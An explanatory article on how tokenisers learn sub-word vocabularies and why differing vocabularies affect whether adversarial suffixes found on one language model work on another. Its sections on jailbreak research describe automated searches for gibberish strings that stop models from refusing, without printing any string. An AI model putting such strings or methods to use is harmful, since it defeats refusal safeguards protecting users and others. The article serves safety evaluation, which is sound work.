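# Sub-word tokens, differing vocabularies and the transfer of adversarial strings between language models

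## What tokens and adversarial strings are

A language model is a program that continues text one piece, or token, at a time. It computes how likely each possible next token is, adds one of the likely ones, and repeats. A token can be a word, part of a word, a single character or a byte (the small unit in which computers store characters). Each model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary. A separate program, the tokeniser, splits incoming text into tokens from that list and joins the model's output back into text. Developers choose the vocabulary before they train the model, and different developers choose different vocabularies, so two models' tokenisers can split the same sentence differently.

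Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, but researchers have found strings of text, often gibberish, that stop a model from refusing when someone adds them to a request. Some strings found on one model also work on another, though it is not obvious why they should if the second model splits them into different tokens.

### From characters to a predicted token

Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* runs the sentence "Alice is my aunt, so my mother is her" through GPT-2, a small model from 2019 whose internals anyone can inspect. The sentence has 37 characters, counting spaces. GPT-2's tokeniser splits it into ten tokens, one for each of the nine words and one for the comma, and replaces each token with its token ID, which is its number in the vocabulary. A dot in the table stands for a space.

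| Token | ·Alice | ·is | ·my | ·aunt | , | ·so | ·my | ·mother | ·is | ·her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token ID | 14862 | 318 | 616 | 25949 | 11 | 523 | 616 | 2802 | 318 | 607 |

Each word's token here includes the space before the word, and the demo adds a space before "Alice" so that it fits the pattern. The IDs are only labels. "My" gets 616 both times and "her" gets 607, but the closeness of those two numbers has no significance.

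The model computes with embeddings, lists of numbers that each represent a token. GPT-2 keeps its embeddings in a table with 50,257 rows, one for each vocabulary entry, and 768 columns. A token ID is the row to look up. After training, tokens with similar uses tend to have similar rows. In the demo, the closest matches to "aunt", apart from itself, are "Aunt", "niece", "grandmother" and "uncle". The table holds nearly a third of GPT-2's 124 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

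Both occurrences of "my" fetch the same row, so the model adds a second list of numbers that encodes each token's position. Twelve layers of computation follow. Each layer first mixes into every position some information from the positions before it, then transforms each position separately. At the end, the model compares the list of numbers at the last position with the row of every token in the vocabulary, which produces 50,257 scores. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If s(i) is the score of token i, its probability is

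p(i) = e^s(i) / (e^s(1) + e^s(2) + … + e^s(50,257)).

*Transformers* (Wollowski, 2024) gives the example of how likely "fish" is to follow "Thanks for all the". The model assigns a probability to "fish" and to every other token on its list. The program then picks a token, usually one of the more likely ones, appends it to the text and runs the computation again.

The Alice sentence is an easy case because every word in it has its own entry. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) give a harder one in *Transformer Explainer*, their paper on a teaching tool of the same name that runs GPT-2 in a web browser. They show "Data visualization empowers" split into the four tokens "Data", " visualization", " em" and "powers". Nothing in the row for " em" is specific to the word "empowers". The later layers have to combine the word's two parts, which they can do because the tokeniser split the word in the same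 place whenever it appeared in the same form in the training text.

Small changes in a text can affect where the tokeniser splits it. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) point out in *Words and Tokens* that the tokeniser of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, splits "Anyhow" at the start of a sentence into two tokens but keeps "anyhow" after a space as one. The model therefore receives two IDs in the first case and a single, different ID in the second, and has to learn from its training text that they mean the same.

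### Why models use parts of words

Whole words look like the natural unit. One trouble with them is that nobody can finish the list. Jurafsky and Martin count about 31,000 distinct word forms in Shakespeare's 884,000 words, 2 million in a 440-million-word collection of American English, and 13 million in a trillion-word collection from Google, even though that last count leaves out any form with fewer than 40 occurrences. The growth roughly follows a rule that linguists call Herdan's law or Heaps' law:

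|V| = k·N^β

Here |V| is the number of distinct words, N is the length of the text in words, and k and β are constants that depend on the text. Reported values of β often lie between 0.44 and 0.56. At β = 0.5, four times as much text contains twice as many distinct words, and the number never levels off because new names and technical terms keep appearing. A word-level model therefore keeps encountering words outside its vocabulary and has to replace them with a placeholder. Lecture slides from the University of Washington illustrate the damage with a sentence about a fan of the Milky Way, in which the placeholder replaces "Milky".

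Some writing systems also do not mark where words end. Chinese has no spaces between words, and a textbook sentence meaning "Yao Ming reaches the finals" has three words by one scholarly standard and five by another.

A long list also adds parameters to a model. Each entry needs a row of numbers at the input and, unless the model uses one table for both, as GPT-2 does, another at the output. Adam Mickiewicz University's *Tokenizers* calculates that, for a list of 100,000 tokens and embeddings of 4,096 numbers, the width of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the two tables take about 820 million parameters. At the same width, a list of 1.75 million word forms would take over 14 billion, more than the entire model.

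Using single characters as tokens solves all of this but makes the sequence of tokens much longer. In the part of a model that relates tokens to one another, the work grows with the square of their number, so five and a half times as many tokens need about thirty times as many comparisons. Information also has to travel across more tokens, since the start and end of a 20-word English sentence might be over 100 characters apart.

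*Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) compares several ways of splitting the German half of its translation data into units. For each method, it counts how many units in a separate test text are missing from the resulting vocabulary.

| Unit | Length of the training text, in units | Distinct units | Unknown units in the test text |
|---|---|---|---|
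| Words | 100 million | 1,750,000 | 1,079 |
| Characters | 550 million | 3,000 | 0 |
| Pairs of characters | 306 million | 20,000 | 34 |
| Sub-words | 112 million | 63,000 | 0 |

Sub-words are pieces of varying length. Common words stay whole, and rare ones are split into parts. Dividing text into sub-words makes it only 12% longer than dividing it into words, with a vocabulary about one twenty-eighth the size and no unknown words in the test. Sub-words also improved the translation of rare words from English to German. The best sub-word system scored 41.8% on a measure that combines precision and recall, against 36.8% for a word-level system that looked up unknown words in a dictionary. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a model trained on text that contains "low" and "newer" but not "lower", which can still process "lower" as "low" plus "er".

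Current vocabularies contain about 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, which an algorithm picks by counting frequent sequences in a large body of text. Tokens do not necessarily match units of meaning, and the language that dominated that text generally needs fewer of them. GPT-4o's tokeniser splits a 16-word Spanish recipe sentence into 33 tokens and its 14-word English translation into 18.

Most of these algorithms start from bytes. A byte has only 256 possible values, so a vocabulary that contains all 256 can encode any text, one byte at a time if necessary. This matters for adversarial strings because a word-level model would receive gibberish as a row of placeholders, whereas a model with a byte-level vocabulary always receives real tokens, though perhaps different ones from the next model.

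### Adversarial suffixes and their success rate

An adversarial suffix is a string that someone adds to the end of a request to make a model answer what its developers trained it to refuse. Researchers find these strings by automated search over the tokens of one model, and the strings usually read as nonsense. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues reported that some of the strings they found this way also worked on other models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5, whose weights (trained parameters) are not public.

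The source is the model on which the search runs, and a target is any other model on which someone tries the finished string. A string transfers if it succeeds on a target. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested such strings, which they call triggers, on 13 open models and found no consistent transfer among them. They dispute the belief, which many people took from the 2023 results, that these strings transfer universally. They could reproduce part of the earlier work, including the success on GPT-3.5.

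Claims like these rest on the attack success rate, the share of test requests to which a model gives a harmful answer when the string is present. Suppose a model answers 2 of 25 requests harmfully without the suffix (8%) and 12 with it (48%). The suffix has added 40 percentage points. Now suppose a second model also gives 2 harmful answers without the suffix, but only 3 with it. Its attack success rate is 12%, but the suffix accounts for only 4 points of that, a difference of one answer that could easily be chance.

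Meade and colleagues rightly report this difference instead of the raw rate. One of their models, Koala-7B, gave harmful answers to 32% of the requests in one standard test set with no suffix. A string that had no effect would therefore have a raw rate of 32% there, which could be mistaken for transfer. But their version of the measure sets negative differences to zero, which hides any case where a string makes a model more cautious.

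The rate also depends on how researchers judge whether an answer is harmful, so two papers can report different rates for the same behaviour. Zou and colleagues used a program that searches answers for particular phrases. Meade and colleagues considered that method brittle and used Llama-Guard, a separate language model that labels answers as harmful or harmless.

### The search picks tokens, but text is what travels

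The search on a source model uses that model's own tokens and selects them by their effect on that model. It produces a list of token IDs, which another model can use directly only if it has the same vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin's GPT-4o example includes the ID 147065, but GPT-2's embedding table has only 50,257 rows. Embeddings can't be transferred directly either, since a list of 768 numbers does not fit a model that takes 4,096, and even at equal length the numbers would come from a separate training run.

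The source model's tokeniser joins the tokens into text, and the target model's tokeniser splits that text again using its own vocabulary. For example, the source's tokens might be " em" and "powers". If the target's vocabulary contains " empowers" whole, the two tokens become one, and the target looks up an embedding that has no counterpart in the source. If it contains neither the word nor those halves, the tokeniser splits the text at different points. Ordinary prose probably keeps most of its token boundaries, because most large vocabularies contain common English words whole, but nonsense strings are less likely to keep theirs.

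An early sign that inconsistent splits can do harm came from a single translation system. When Sennrich and colleagues learned separate vocabularies for English and Russian, the two sometimes split the same name in different places, and the system inserted or dropped letters when it carried names across. With one joint vocabulary, its score on words absent from the training data rose from 15.6% to 18.3%. The gain is modest, and a translation system that spells names is very different from a chat model that reads gibberish.

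Meade and colleagues ran some searches on two models at once, which worked only if the models shared a tokeniser, so they could not pair Google's Gemma or the Starling models with Meta's Llama 2. Strings made on the smaller Llama 2 chat model failed on the larger one, even though the two share a tokeniser, while the strings that worked on GPT-3.5 came from models with a different vocabulary. A shared vocabulary is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for transfer, though how much it matters is harder to say.

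The answer affects how much an outsider can learn from a safety test. Suppose an evaluator takes a suffix that works on an open model, tries it on a commercial model and gets no harmful answers to 25 requests. The commercial model may have learned to refuse robustly. But its tokeniser may instead have split the string into tokens very different from the ones the search chose. In that case the test is weak evidence about the refusal training, and a string made on a better-matched source model might succeed. A successful attack is easier to interpret. If the string raises the rate of harmful answers well above its level without the string, the weakness is real, however the tokeniser split the text.

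Meade and colleagues draw few conclusions from closed models because the company may have secretly patched the model against known strings, and outsiders cannot see what filters or hidden instructions surround it. The tokeniser can be another unknown. OpenAI keeps GPT-4o's weights private, but its tokeniser is public and runs on a web page, so an evaluator can check how it splits a string. If a company publishes neither the weights nor the tokeniser, an evaluator cannot tell whether a string failed because the model resisted it or because it was split into different tokens from those intended.

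## How a sub-word vocabulary is learned

To make a tokeniser, a developer runs a learning algorithm on a sample of text. The algorithm produces a vocabulary and any rules or numbers the tokeniser needs to split new text. The developer then freezes both, and only after that does the model's training start, on text the tokeniser has turned into token IDs. Learning the vocabulary can take little time. TensorFlow's guide *Subword tokenizers* includes a run that learns a Portuguese vocabulary with a target size of 8,000 tokens in under a minute and a half.

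Because the steps are separate, one tokeniser can serve several models. Meta's OPT models, for example, reuse GPT-2's tokeniser directly (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, *TokSuite*, 2026).

Changing the vocabulary of a trained model is much harder, because a token ID is a row number in the model's embedding table. If a developer renumbered GPT-2's vocabulary, the model would look up "aunt" and get a row it had learned for some other token. A new token would need a new row, whose 768 numbers would be useless until further training gave them suitable values. New tokens also change how the tokeniser splits familiar text. If " empowers" became a single token, GPT-2 would no longer receive " em" and "powers", the two tokens from which it learned the word. Further training can repair this, but it costs money and may make the model worse at things it already does well, so an early gap in a vocabulary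 tends to persist. The tokeniser of Google's T5 models cannot represent curly braces, and Altıntaş and colleagues note that this makes T5 a poor fit for many programming languages.

Most sub-word vocabularies come from one of three algorithms: byte-pair encoding, WordPiece and Unigram.

### Byte-pair encoding

Byte-pair encoding (BPE) began as a way to shrink files. Gage (1994), in *A New Algorithm for Data Compression*, describes a program that finds the most frequent pair of adjacent bytes in a file, replaces every occurrence with a byte value that the file does not use, and repeats. In his example, the string ABABCABCD, the pair AB occurs three times, so the program replaces it with X and gets XXCXCD. XC now occurs twice, and replacing it with Y gives XYYD, which has four symbols instead of the original nine. The program also saves a table (X = AB, Y = XC) so that another program can reverse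 the substitutions.

Y stands for a pair that contains X, and much of the method's compression comes from this kind of nesting. For example, ten substitutions reduce a run of 1,024 identical bytes to a single byte. The process ends when no pair is frequent enough to be worth replacing, or when no unused byte values remain.

About twenty years later, Sennrich and colleagues adapted the method to split words for their translation system. They merged characters instead of bytes and gave each merged pair a new entry in the vocabulary, so the algorithm could not run out of symbols. It stops after a number of merges that the developer chooses. They also kept one table and applied it to words that were not in the training text, whereas Gage's method builds a new table for each block of data and uses it only to decompress that block.

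The toy example in their program listing, here called corpus A, contains "low" 5 times, "lower" 2 times, "newest" 6 times and "widest" 3 times. An underscore (_) marks the end of each word. The algorithm first splits every word into single symbols, which gives 95 symbols of 11 kinds.

Next the algorithm counts adjacent pairs within each word, because earlier rules (pre-tokenisation) have split the text into chunks that tokens may not cross. The pair e + s occurs 9 times, 6 in "newest" and 3 in "widest". The pairs s + t and t + _ also occur 9 times, w + e occurs 8 times, and l + o and o + w occur 7 times each. Ties go to the pair encountered first, so the algorithm merges e + s first. It then counts again, because every merge changes the pairs around it.

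| Merge | Pair joined | Occurrences | New token | Symbols left in corpus A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es | 86 |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est | 77 |
| 3 | est + _ | 9 | est_ | 68 |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo | 61 |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low | 54 |

Each merge here shortens the corpus by the number of times the pair occurs and adds one token to the vocabulary. Five merges therefore increase the vocabulary from the 11 original symbols to 16. The size of any BPE vocabulary, before special tokens are added, is the number of original symbols plus the number of merges. Sennrich and colleagues used 59,500 merges to learn a vocabulary for one language and 89,500 to learn a joint vocabulary for two.

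Five more merges on corpus A produce ne, new and newest_ (6 occurrences each), low_ (5) and wi (3). "Newest" and "low" are now single tokens, each with its end marker. "Lower", which occurs only twice, is still split into low + e + r + _ after all ten merges.

To encode a new word, the tokeniser splits it into single symbols and replays the merges in the order they were learned. For example, corpus A does not contain "lowest", so the tokeniser starts with l + o + w + e + s + t + _. The first three merges turn the last four symbols into est_, and the next two build low. None of the later merges applies, so the result is low + est_, which is also how a person would divide the word.

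The rule for ties affects the vocabulary even when the corpus and the number of merges stay the same. If ties went to the pair seen last, the first three merges would be t_, st_ and est_, and the next two would be ow and low. Both versions end up with low and est_, so they encode "lowest" in the same way. But the original version splits "lost" into lo + s + t + _, while the other splits it into l + o + st_ because only the second has a token for the ending.

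BPE also keeps tokens in the vocabulary that it used only to build longer ones. After five merges, es, est and lo no longer appear in the encoded corpus, because every occurrence has become part of est_ or low. Sennrich and colleagues found a real case in which every occurrence of "safeguar" had become part of "safeguard". If a model's vocabulary keeps such a token, the model has an embedding for it but may rarely or never be trained on it, and a search for adversarial strings that considers the whole vocabulary can still select it.

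### WordPiece

WordPiece is an older Google algorithm, best known from the language model BERT. It resembles BPE in that it builds longer tokens out of shorter ones, but it differs in which pair it joins first. Hugging Face's *WordPiece tokenization*, a tutorial from a company that hosts open models and publishes software for them, gives the usual formula:

score(a, b) = count(ab) / (count(a) × count(b))

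Here count(ab) is how often a and b occur side by side, and the other two counts are how often each occurs overall. Dividing by them favours pairs whose symbols seldom occur apart. Corpus A shows how much the choice of rule matters.

| Pair | Count of the pair | Count of the first symbol | Count of the second symbol | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i + d | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3/9 = 0.33 |
| l + o | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7/49 = 0.14 |
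| s + t | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9/81 = 0.11 |
| e + s | 9 | 17 | 9 | 9/153 = 0.06 |

BPE merges e + s first, but by this formula the first merge is i + d. The letter e occurs 17 times, often without an s after it, while i and d occur only in "widest" and always together. The formula handles rare symbols poorly. Two characters that each occur only once in the sample, side by side, get the maximum score of 1, so a pair from a single foreign name could outrank every common pair.

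It is also doubtful that Google did exactly this. Hugging Face calls its account a "best guess", since Google never released the training code. Kudo (2018), in *Subword Regularization*, writes that WordPiece selects pairs by likelihood (how probable the sample is under a simple statistical model of the text), whereas BPE selects them by frequency. The formula is related to likelihood but leaves out how many times the merge would help. Suppose the model treats symbols as independent and gives each a probability equal to its share of corpus A. Joining s and t then raises the natural logarithm of the corpus's probability by 29.8, joining l and o by 25.0, and joining i and d by 13.3. A strict likelihood rule would therefore start with s + t, which differs from both earlier answers for the same four words.

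The program documented in TensorFlow's guide, which follows BERT's own implementation, works from whole words downwards and keeps any string that occurs more often than a threshold, without scoring pairs. In the guide's example, a sample contains "human" 113 times and "humas" 3 times. Suppose the threshold is 100. The program counts every substring, so "huma" has a count of 116. It goes through the substrings from longest to shortest and keeps "human". It then subtracts 113 from the count of each prefix of "human", which leaves "huma" with 3, too few to keep. It subtracts these occurrences because a tokeniser with "human" in its vocabulary will never need "huma" to encode that word.

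This first pass still keeps too many substrings because it subtracts counts only from the beginnings of words. For example, "uman" survives even though the tokeniser would never use it. In later passes, the program splits each word with the vocabulary from the previous pass and counts only substrings that start at one of the splits. It typically makes four passes, though according to the guide only the first two really matter. The program repeats the whole procedure with different thresholds to reach the vocabulary size the developer asked for.

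Hugging Face's Tokenizers library learns the vocabulary with BPE when a user asks for WordPiece, so the name is a poor guide to how a vocabulary was learned. Tokenisers called WordPiece do encode text in the same way, by looking for the longest match.

### Unigram

Kudo proposed the Unigram method as an alternative to BPE. It works in the opposite direction, starting with a large list of candidate tokens and removing the least useful ones until the list is short enough. To judge usefulness it needs a probability for each token. It assumes that tokens occur independently of one another, so that the probability of a sequence of tokens x₁, …, x_M is a product:

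P(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(x_M)

This model of language is crude and ignores word order, but the method uses it only to compare ways of splitting the same text.

Corpus A is the example again, with a candidate list of its 11 single symbols and the four longer strings lo, low, est_ and west_. The starting guess for each token's probability is the number of times it occurs anywhere in the corpus, divided by the total for the whole list. The single symbols occur 95 times in all and the longer strings 7, 7, 9 and 6 times, so the total is 124. These tokens allow eight ways to split "lowest", five of which are shown below.

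| Split | Probability |
|---|---|
| low + est_ | 7/124 × 9/124 = 0.0041 |
| lo + west_ | 7/124 × 6/124 = 0.0027 |
| lo + w + est_ | 0.0005 |
| l + o + west_ | 0.0002 |
| l + o + w + e + s + t + _ | 0.00000004 |

Each additional token multiplies a split's score by another number below 1, so splits with fewer tokens usually score higher. Among splits with the same number of tokens, those with more frequent tokens score higher.

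The starting guess counts some letters several times. The end of "newest" adds to the counts for both west_ and est_, although any one split can use only one of them. The method corrects this by fitting the probabilities with a standard procedure called expectation-maximisation (EM). In the first half of each round, EM divides each word's count among all its possible splits in proportion to their probabilities. For "newest", which occurs six times, the splits with west_ get 84% of the count, or 5.0, and those with w + est_ get 16%, or 1.0. Adding almost all of the three occurrences of "widest" gives est_ a new count of about 4.0, down from 9.

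In the second half, the method divides the new counts by their total to get new probabilities, and then the next round begins. *LangMAP* (2026) explains the procedure as ordinary estimation from counts, except that expected counts take the place of observed ones. After one round on corpus A, low + est_ is six times as probable as lo + west_ where it had been only one and a half times as probable. The quantity that the fitting increases is

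L = Σ log P(X), where P(X) = Σ P(x) over every possible split x of the text X.

The method then prunes the vocabulary. For each token, it estimates how far L would fall if the token were removed and the text had to use the next best split. The figures here use the starting probabilities to keep the arithmetic short. Removing lo leaves L unchanged, because no word in corpus A has lo in its best split. Removing west_ reduces L by 9.9, because "newest" can use w + est_ instead. Removing low reduces L by 14.3. Removing est_ reduces L the most, by 20.0, because "widest" would then have to end in four single symbols. If two of the four tokens must go, the method drops lo and west_. Running a round of EM first widens the gaps between these losses but doesn't change their order.

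Single characters always stay in the list, so the tokeniser can split any word made of them. In Kudo's description, each round of pruning keeps about 80% of the tokens, and fitting and pruning alternate until the list reaches its target size. Unlike BPE, the method does not keep a token such as est merely because it was a step in building est_.

The estimates are approximate. The loss of 14.3 for "low" assumes that "lo" is still available to replace it, which is wrong if the same round removes both. *Which Pieces Does Unigram Tokenization Really Need?* (Land and Pinter, 2025) mentions a related problem with "courthouse", where the estimate does not account for the possibility that removing "thou" makes "court" + "house" the best split.

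Land and Pinter found that SentencePiece, Google's open-source library and the reference implementation of Unigram, runs two rounds of EM before each pruning and discards tokens whose expected count is below 0.5. Once the list is within about 10% of its target size, SentencePiece stops estimating losses and cuts the least probable tokens. Land and Pinter complain that online tutorials simplify the method so much that they describe it incorrectly. Hugging Face's *Unigram tokenization* may be an example, since it takes token probabilities from raw substring counts, like the starting guess above, and never fits them.

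Much of this procedure made little difference in their tests. One to five rounds of EM gave similar results. The initial list of candidates mattered more when the sample was small. SentencePiece searches for repeated strings in unbroken text, so in "the old man the boat" it finds "the" with a space after it and rejects that string because of the space, and "the" alone never becomes a candidate. Land and Pinter collected candidates from separate words instead. The final vocabularies of the two approaches overlapped by only 79% with 30 megabytes of text per language, and by 96% with 300 megabytes.

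They also compared Unigram with BPE on text in six languages. With vocabularies of about 32,000 tokens, Unigram needed 54.0 million tokens for the text and BPE 53.8 million. For English, they measured how many of the boundaries between meaningful parts of words were also token boundaries. Unigram scored 0.61 and BPE 0.19. Kudo had earlier found that translation systems using the two methods performed about equally well when each used a single split per sentence. So two tokenisers can need almost the same number of tokens for a text, and support models of similar quality, while splitting its words in quite different places.

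### Byte-level vocabularies and byte fallback

In all the examples so far, the shortest tokens are the characters in the sample, so a character missing from the sample has no token. *Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction* (2024) calls a vocabulary open if it contains every basic character, because its tokens can then represent any string of those characters. But Unicode, the international standard that numbers the characters of the world's writing systems, includes well over 100,000. Including them all would fill most of a typical vocabulary with characters that almost never appear in the model's input.

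Byte-level BPE avoids this by working on bytes, as Gage's algorithm did. Computers usually store text as UTF-8, which represents each character as one to four bytes. An unaccented English letter takes one byte, "é" takes two (the values 195 and 169) and the euro sign takes three. The algorithm starts with the 256 possible byte values and merges frequent pairs of bytes just as it would merge characters. According to Hugging Face's *Tokenization algorithms*, GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens consists of 256 bytes, 50,000 tokens created by merges and one special token for the end of a text. The first GPT model's tokeniser started from 478 characters and made 40,000 merges, giving a vocabulary of 40,478.

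A byte-level tokeniser first splits the four letters of "café" into five symbols, because "é" takes up two bytes. Whether those two bytes ever become one token depends on how often the letter occurs in the sample. If they don't, the model receives two tokens for "é", neither of which is a character by itself.

With byte fallback, the developer keeps characters as the starting symbols but also reserves 256 entries for the bytes. The tokeniser uses these only to spell out characters that have no token of their own, so a rare emoji might take four tokens. In a byte-level vocabulary the same emoji can take fewer, because the algorithm may have merged some of its bytes. The vocabulary of Google's ByT5 model has no learned tokens, only the 256 bytes and three special tokens.

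Without such a provision, how much text is lost to one missing character depends on the tokeniser. Hugging Face's WordPiece tutorial uses a toy vocabulary with no token for an "m" at the start of a word, so its tokeniser replaces all of "mug" with a single placeholder for unknown text. A BPE tokeniser would replace only the "m". A nonsense string with unusual symbols could therefore lose whole chunks under WordPiece where BPE would lose only the symbols themselves.

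### From a vocabulary to a split

Learning a vocabulary and encoding text with it are separate operations, and each of the three methods encodes text in its own way.

| Method | What the tokeniser stores | How it encodes new text |
|---|---|---|
| BPE | The vocabulary and the merges, in order | Replays the merges |
| WordPiece | The vocabulary | Takes the longest match, again and again, from the left |
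| Unigram | The vocabulary and a probability for each token | Finds the most probable split |

The rule for splitting words can change the result even when the vocabulary is the same. For example, BPE learned a vocabulary from corpus A in ten merges, and the word "nest" is not in that corpus. Replaying the merges on "nest" builds es, est and then est_, so the word becomes n + est_. The merge of n and e comes sixth and cannot apply, because the e is already part of est_.

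The longest-match rule starts at the left of the word and takes the longest token that matches, which here is ne. The vocabulary has only single symbols for the remaining "st" and the end marker, so the result is ne + s + t + _, which is four tokens instead of two. The rule never revises an early choice, even if it leads to a worse split of the rest of the word, but it is simple and fast. Song, Salcianu and colleagues (2020), in *Fast WordPiece Tokenization*, designed a version whose running time grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

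A Unigram tokeniser compares the probabilities of whole splits. With probabilities estimated from substring counts, as before, n + est_ is the most probable split, about 180 times as probable as ne + s + t + _. BPE gives the same split here, but the two methods need not always agree.

Unigram tokenisers find the best split with the Viterbi algorithm, which moves through the text one character at a time and stores only the best split up to each point. Checking every split separately would take far too long, because the number of splits grows exponentially with the length of the text. In the earlier example of "lowest", the best split up to the w is the single token low. At the end of the word, the algorithm compares three candidates and chooses the first: the best split of "low" followed by est_, the best split of "lo" followed by west_, and the best split of "lowest" followed by the end marker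 alone. According to *What Language is This?* (2026), the time this takes grows with the length of the text multiplied by the length of the longest token.

Developers can also combine one method's vocabulary with another's encoding rule. *LangMAP* fits Unigram-style probabilities to a fixed vocabulary and skips the pruning. The vocabulary can come from BPE or from an already trained model. Predicting how a model's tokenizer will split a string therefore requires knowing the encoding rule and, for BPE, the order of the merges, as well as the vocabulary.

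All three rules normally return one split for a given text, called its canonical tokenisation. The vocabulary nearly always allows other splits. Kudo lists five ways to split "Hello world" with one vocabulary. As Hell + o + world, it has the IDs 13586, 137 and 255, and as H + ello + world it has 320, 7363 and 255. The text is identical, but a model receives different inputs. A model trains only on the canonical split unless its developers deliberately vary the splits.

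## Why vocabularies differ between models

Two developers who run the same algorithm with the same settings can get tokenisers that split a word in different places if their training text differs. Developers also choose different algorithms and vocabulary sizes, and they write different rules for accents, digits and spaces.

### A different sample of text

Corpus A, the toy sample from the previous section, consists of "low", "lower", "newest" and "widest". Suppose a second developer has corpus B, which contains "lower" 6 times, "slow" 4 times and "west" 5 times. Corpus B starts as 81 symbols of 8 kinds. The most frequent pair is w + e, with 6 occurrences in "lower" and 5 in "west", so byte-pair encoding merges it first.

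| Merge | Pair joined | Occurrences | New token | Symbols left in corpus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | w + e | 11 | we | 70 |
| 2 | l + o | 10 | lo | 60 |
| 3 | lo + we | 6 | lowe | 54 |
| 4 | lowe + r | 6 | lower | 48 |
| 5 | lower + _ | 6 | lower_ | 42 |

At the third merge, lo + we, we + r and r + _ tie, and the algorithm merges the pair it encountered first, as it did with corpus A.

Neither corpus contains "lowest". The tokeniser from corpus B builds we, lo and lowe, then stops because its next merge needs an r, which leaves lowe + s + t + _. The tokeniser from corpus A gives low + est_. The two splits share no tokens. They also share no internal boundaries, because tokeniser A splits the word after the w, while tokeniser B splits it after the e, the s and the t.

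This happens even though nine of corpus B's 13 tokens (the 8 single symbols and lo) also exist in corpus A's vocabulary. The tokeniser from corpus A could use s, t and _ here, but it builds est_ instead. More merges wouldn't make the two splits match. The next five on corpus B produce wes, west, west_, slo and slow, yet "lowest" is still split into lowe + s + t + _, because the we needed for wes is already part of lowe when the tokeniser reaches that merge.

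Corpora this small exaggerate the effect. With samples of realistic size, the choice of corpus matters more for rare words, typing errors and nonsense than for common English words. Altıntaş and colleagues give the example of "teh", a common typo for "the". A vocabulary learned from web pages is more likely to contain it as one token than a vocabulary learned from carefully edited text.

The mix of languages in the sample has a larger effect. GPT-2's tokeniser, which OpenAI built for English, uses almost five tokens for an average Farsi word. The tokeniser of mBERT, Google's multilingual version of BERT, uses about one and a half. For English words the averages are much closer, at roughly 1.3 and 1.15 tokens. A search for adversarial strings can pick tokens in any script that the source model's vocabulary covers. If it picks a Farsi word that is a single token, the tokeniser of a target model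 with a mostly English vocabulary may split that word into several fragments.

### Algorithm and size

The choice of algorithm changes the vocabulary even when the sample stays the same. Hugging Face's formula for WordPiece divides the count of a pair by the product of its two symbols' counts. In corpus B, w + e scores 11/(15 × 11) = 0.07, because w occurs 15 times and often without an e after it. The pair s + t scores 5/(9 × 5) = 0.11, so it is merged first. With the same rule for ties, the first five merges are st, lo, slo, er and est. WordPiece's longest-match rule then splits "lowest" into lo + w + est + _. BPE, trained on the same three words, splits it into lowe + s + t + _, which has only the end marker in common with WordPiece's split.

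Some tokenisers use none of the three usual algorithms. TokenMonster, an independent project, learns its token boundaries without first splitting the text into chunks. It looks ahead when encoding text and, unlike WordPiece, can revise a choice that would lead to a worse split.

Vocabulary size is a milder cause of disagreement, at least under BPE. A developer who asks for a larger vocabulary from the same sample gets the same merges followed by some more. The larger tokeniser therefore joins tokens that the smaller one keeps apart, but it adds no boundaries. After five merges on corpus B, "west" is we + s + t + _, and after eight it is the single token west_. The model still has to learn a new embedding for west_, so the input differs even though no boundary has been added.

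In practice, vocabulary size and the sample of text tend to change together. The 14 tokenisers that Altıntaş and colleagues compare range from 259 entries for Google's byte-based ByT5 to just over 256,000 for Google's open model Gemma 2 and Meta's multilingual model XGLM. Google increased the vocabulary from 32,000 tokens in T5 to 256,000 in the multilingual version, mT5. Comparing the two models therefore doesn't show how much of the difference in how they split text comes from the number of tokens and how much from the new languages.

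### Accents and look-alike characters

Unicode often has more than one way to write the same visible character. The "é" in "café" can be a single character, or a plain "e" followed by a separate accent character. Readers see no difference, but in UTF-8 the word takes five bytes in the first form and six in the second. Some tokenisers convert text to a standard form, a step called Unicode normalisation, before they split it.

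| Normalisation | Effect on "é" | Tokenisers that use it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Keeps whichever form the writer used | GPT-2, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2, Gemma 2 |
| NFC | Combines letter and accent into one character | Qwen 3, Aya |
| NFD | Separates the letter from the accent | TokenMonster |
| NFKC | Combines them, and also replaces many special characters with plain ones | XGLM |

Without normalisation, a vocabulary can contain two tokens that look identical. However, NFKC normalisation discards information. It turns a superscript 2 into an ordinary 2, so "10²" becomes "102", and later steps cannot recover the exponent.

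Tokenisers also differ in how they handle Unicode's zero-width characters, which are invisible but affect how neighbouring letters join or where a line may break. According to Altıntaş and colleagues, the tokenisers of mBERT and XGLM remove these characters or replace them with standard ones, while most of the others keep them as tokens. A string with many unusual characters can therefore become a different text on a new model before the tokeniser splits it.

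### Contractions, digits and spaces

Most tokenisers next divide the text into chunks (pre-tokenisation), using rules that vary widely. The table shows how six sets of rules divide "we'll" and "route1066", with a slash at each forced boundary. The learned vocabulary then determines whether each chunk is split further.

| Tokeniser | "we'll" | "route1066" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | we / 'll | route / 1066 |
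| Llama 3.2 | we / 'll | route / 106 / 6 |
| GPT-4o | we'll | route / 106 / 6 |
| Qwen 3 | we / 'll | route / 1 / 0 / 6 / 6 |
| BLOOM | we'll | route1066 |
| mBERT | we / ' / ll | route1066 |

No token can cross these boundaries, however common the string is. "We'll" can be a token in the vocabulary of BLOOM, an open multilingual model from 2022, but it couldn't be one in GPT-2's even if OpenAI had learned a million tokens from a sample that contained nothing else. Most tokenisers have no token for "New York" because their rules put a boundary at the space. Some researchers have built tokenisers that allow tokens to cross such boundaries, but few models use them.

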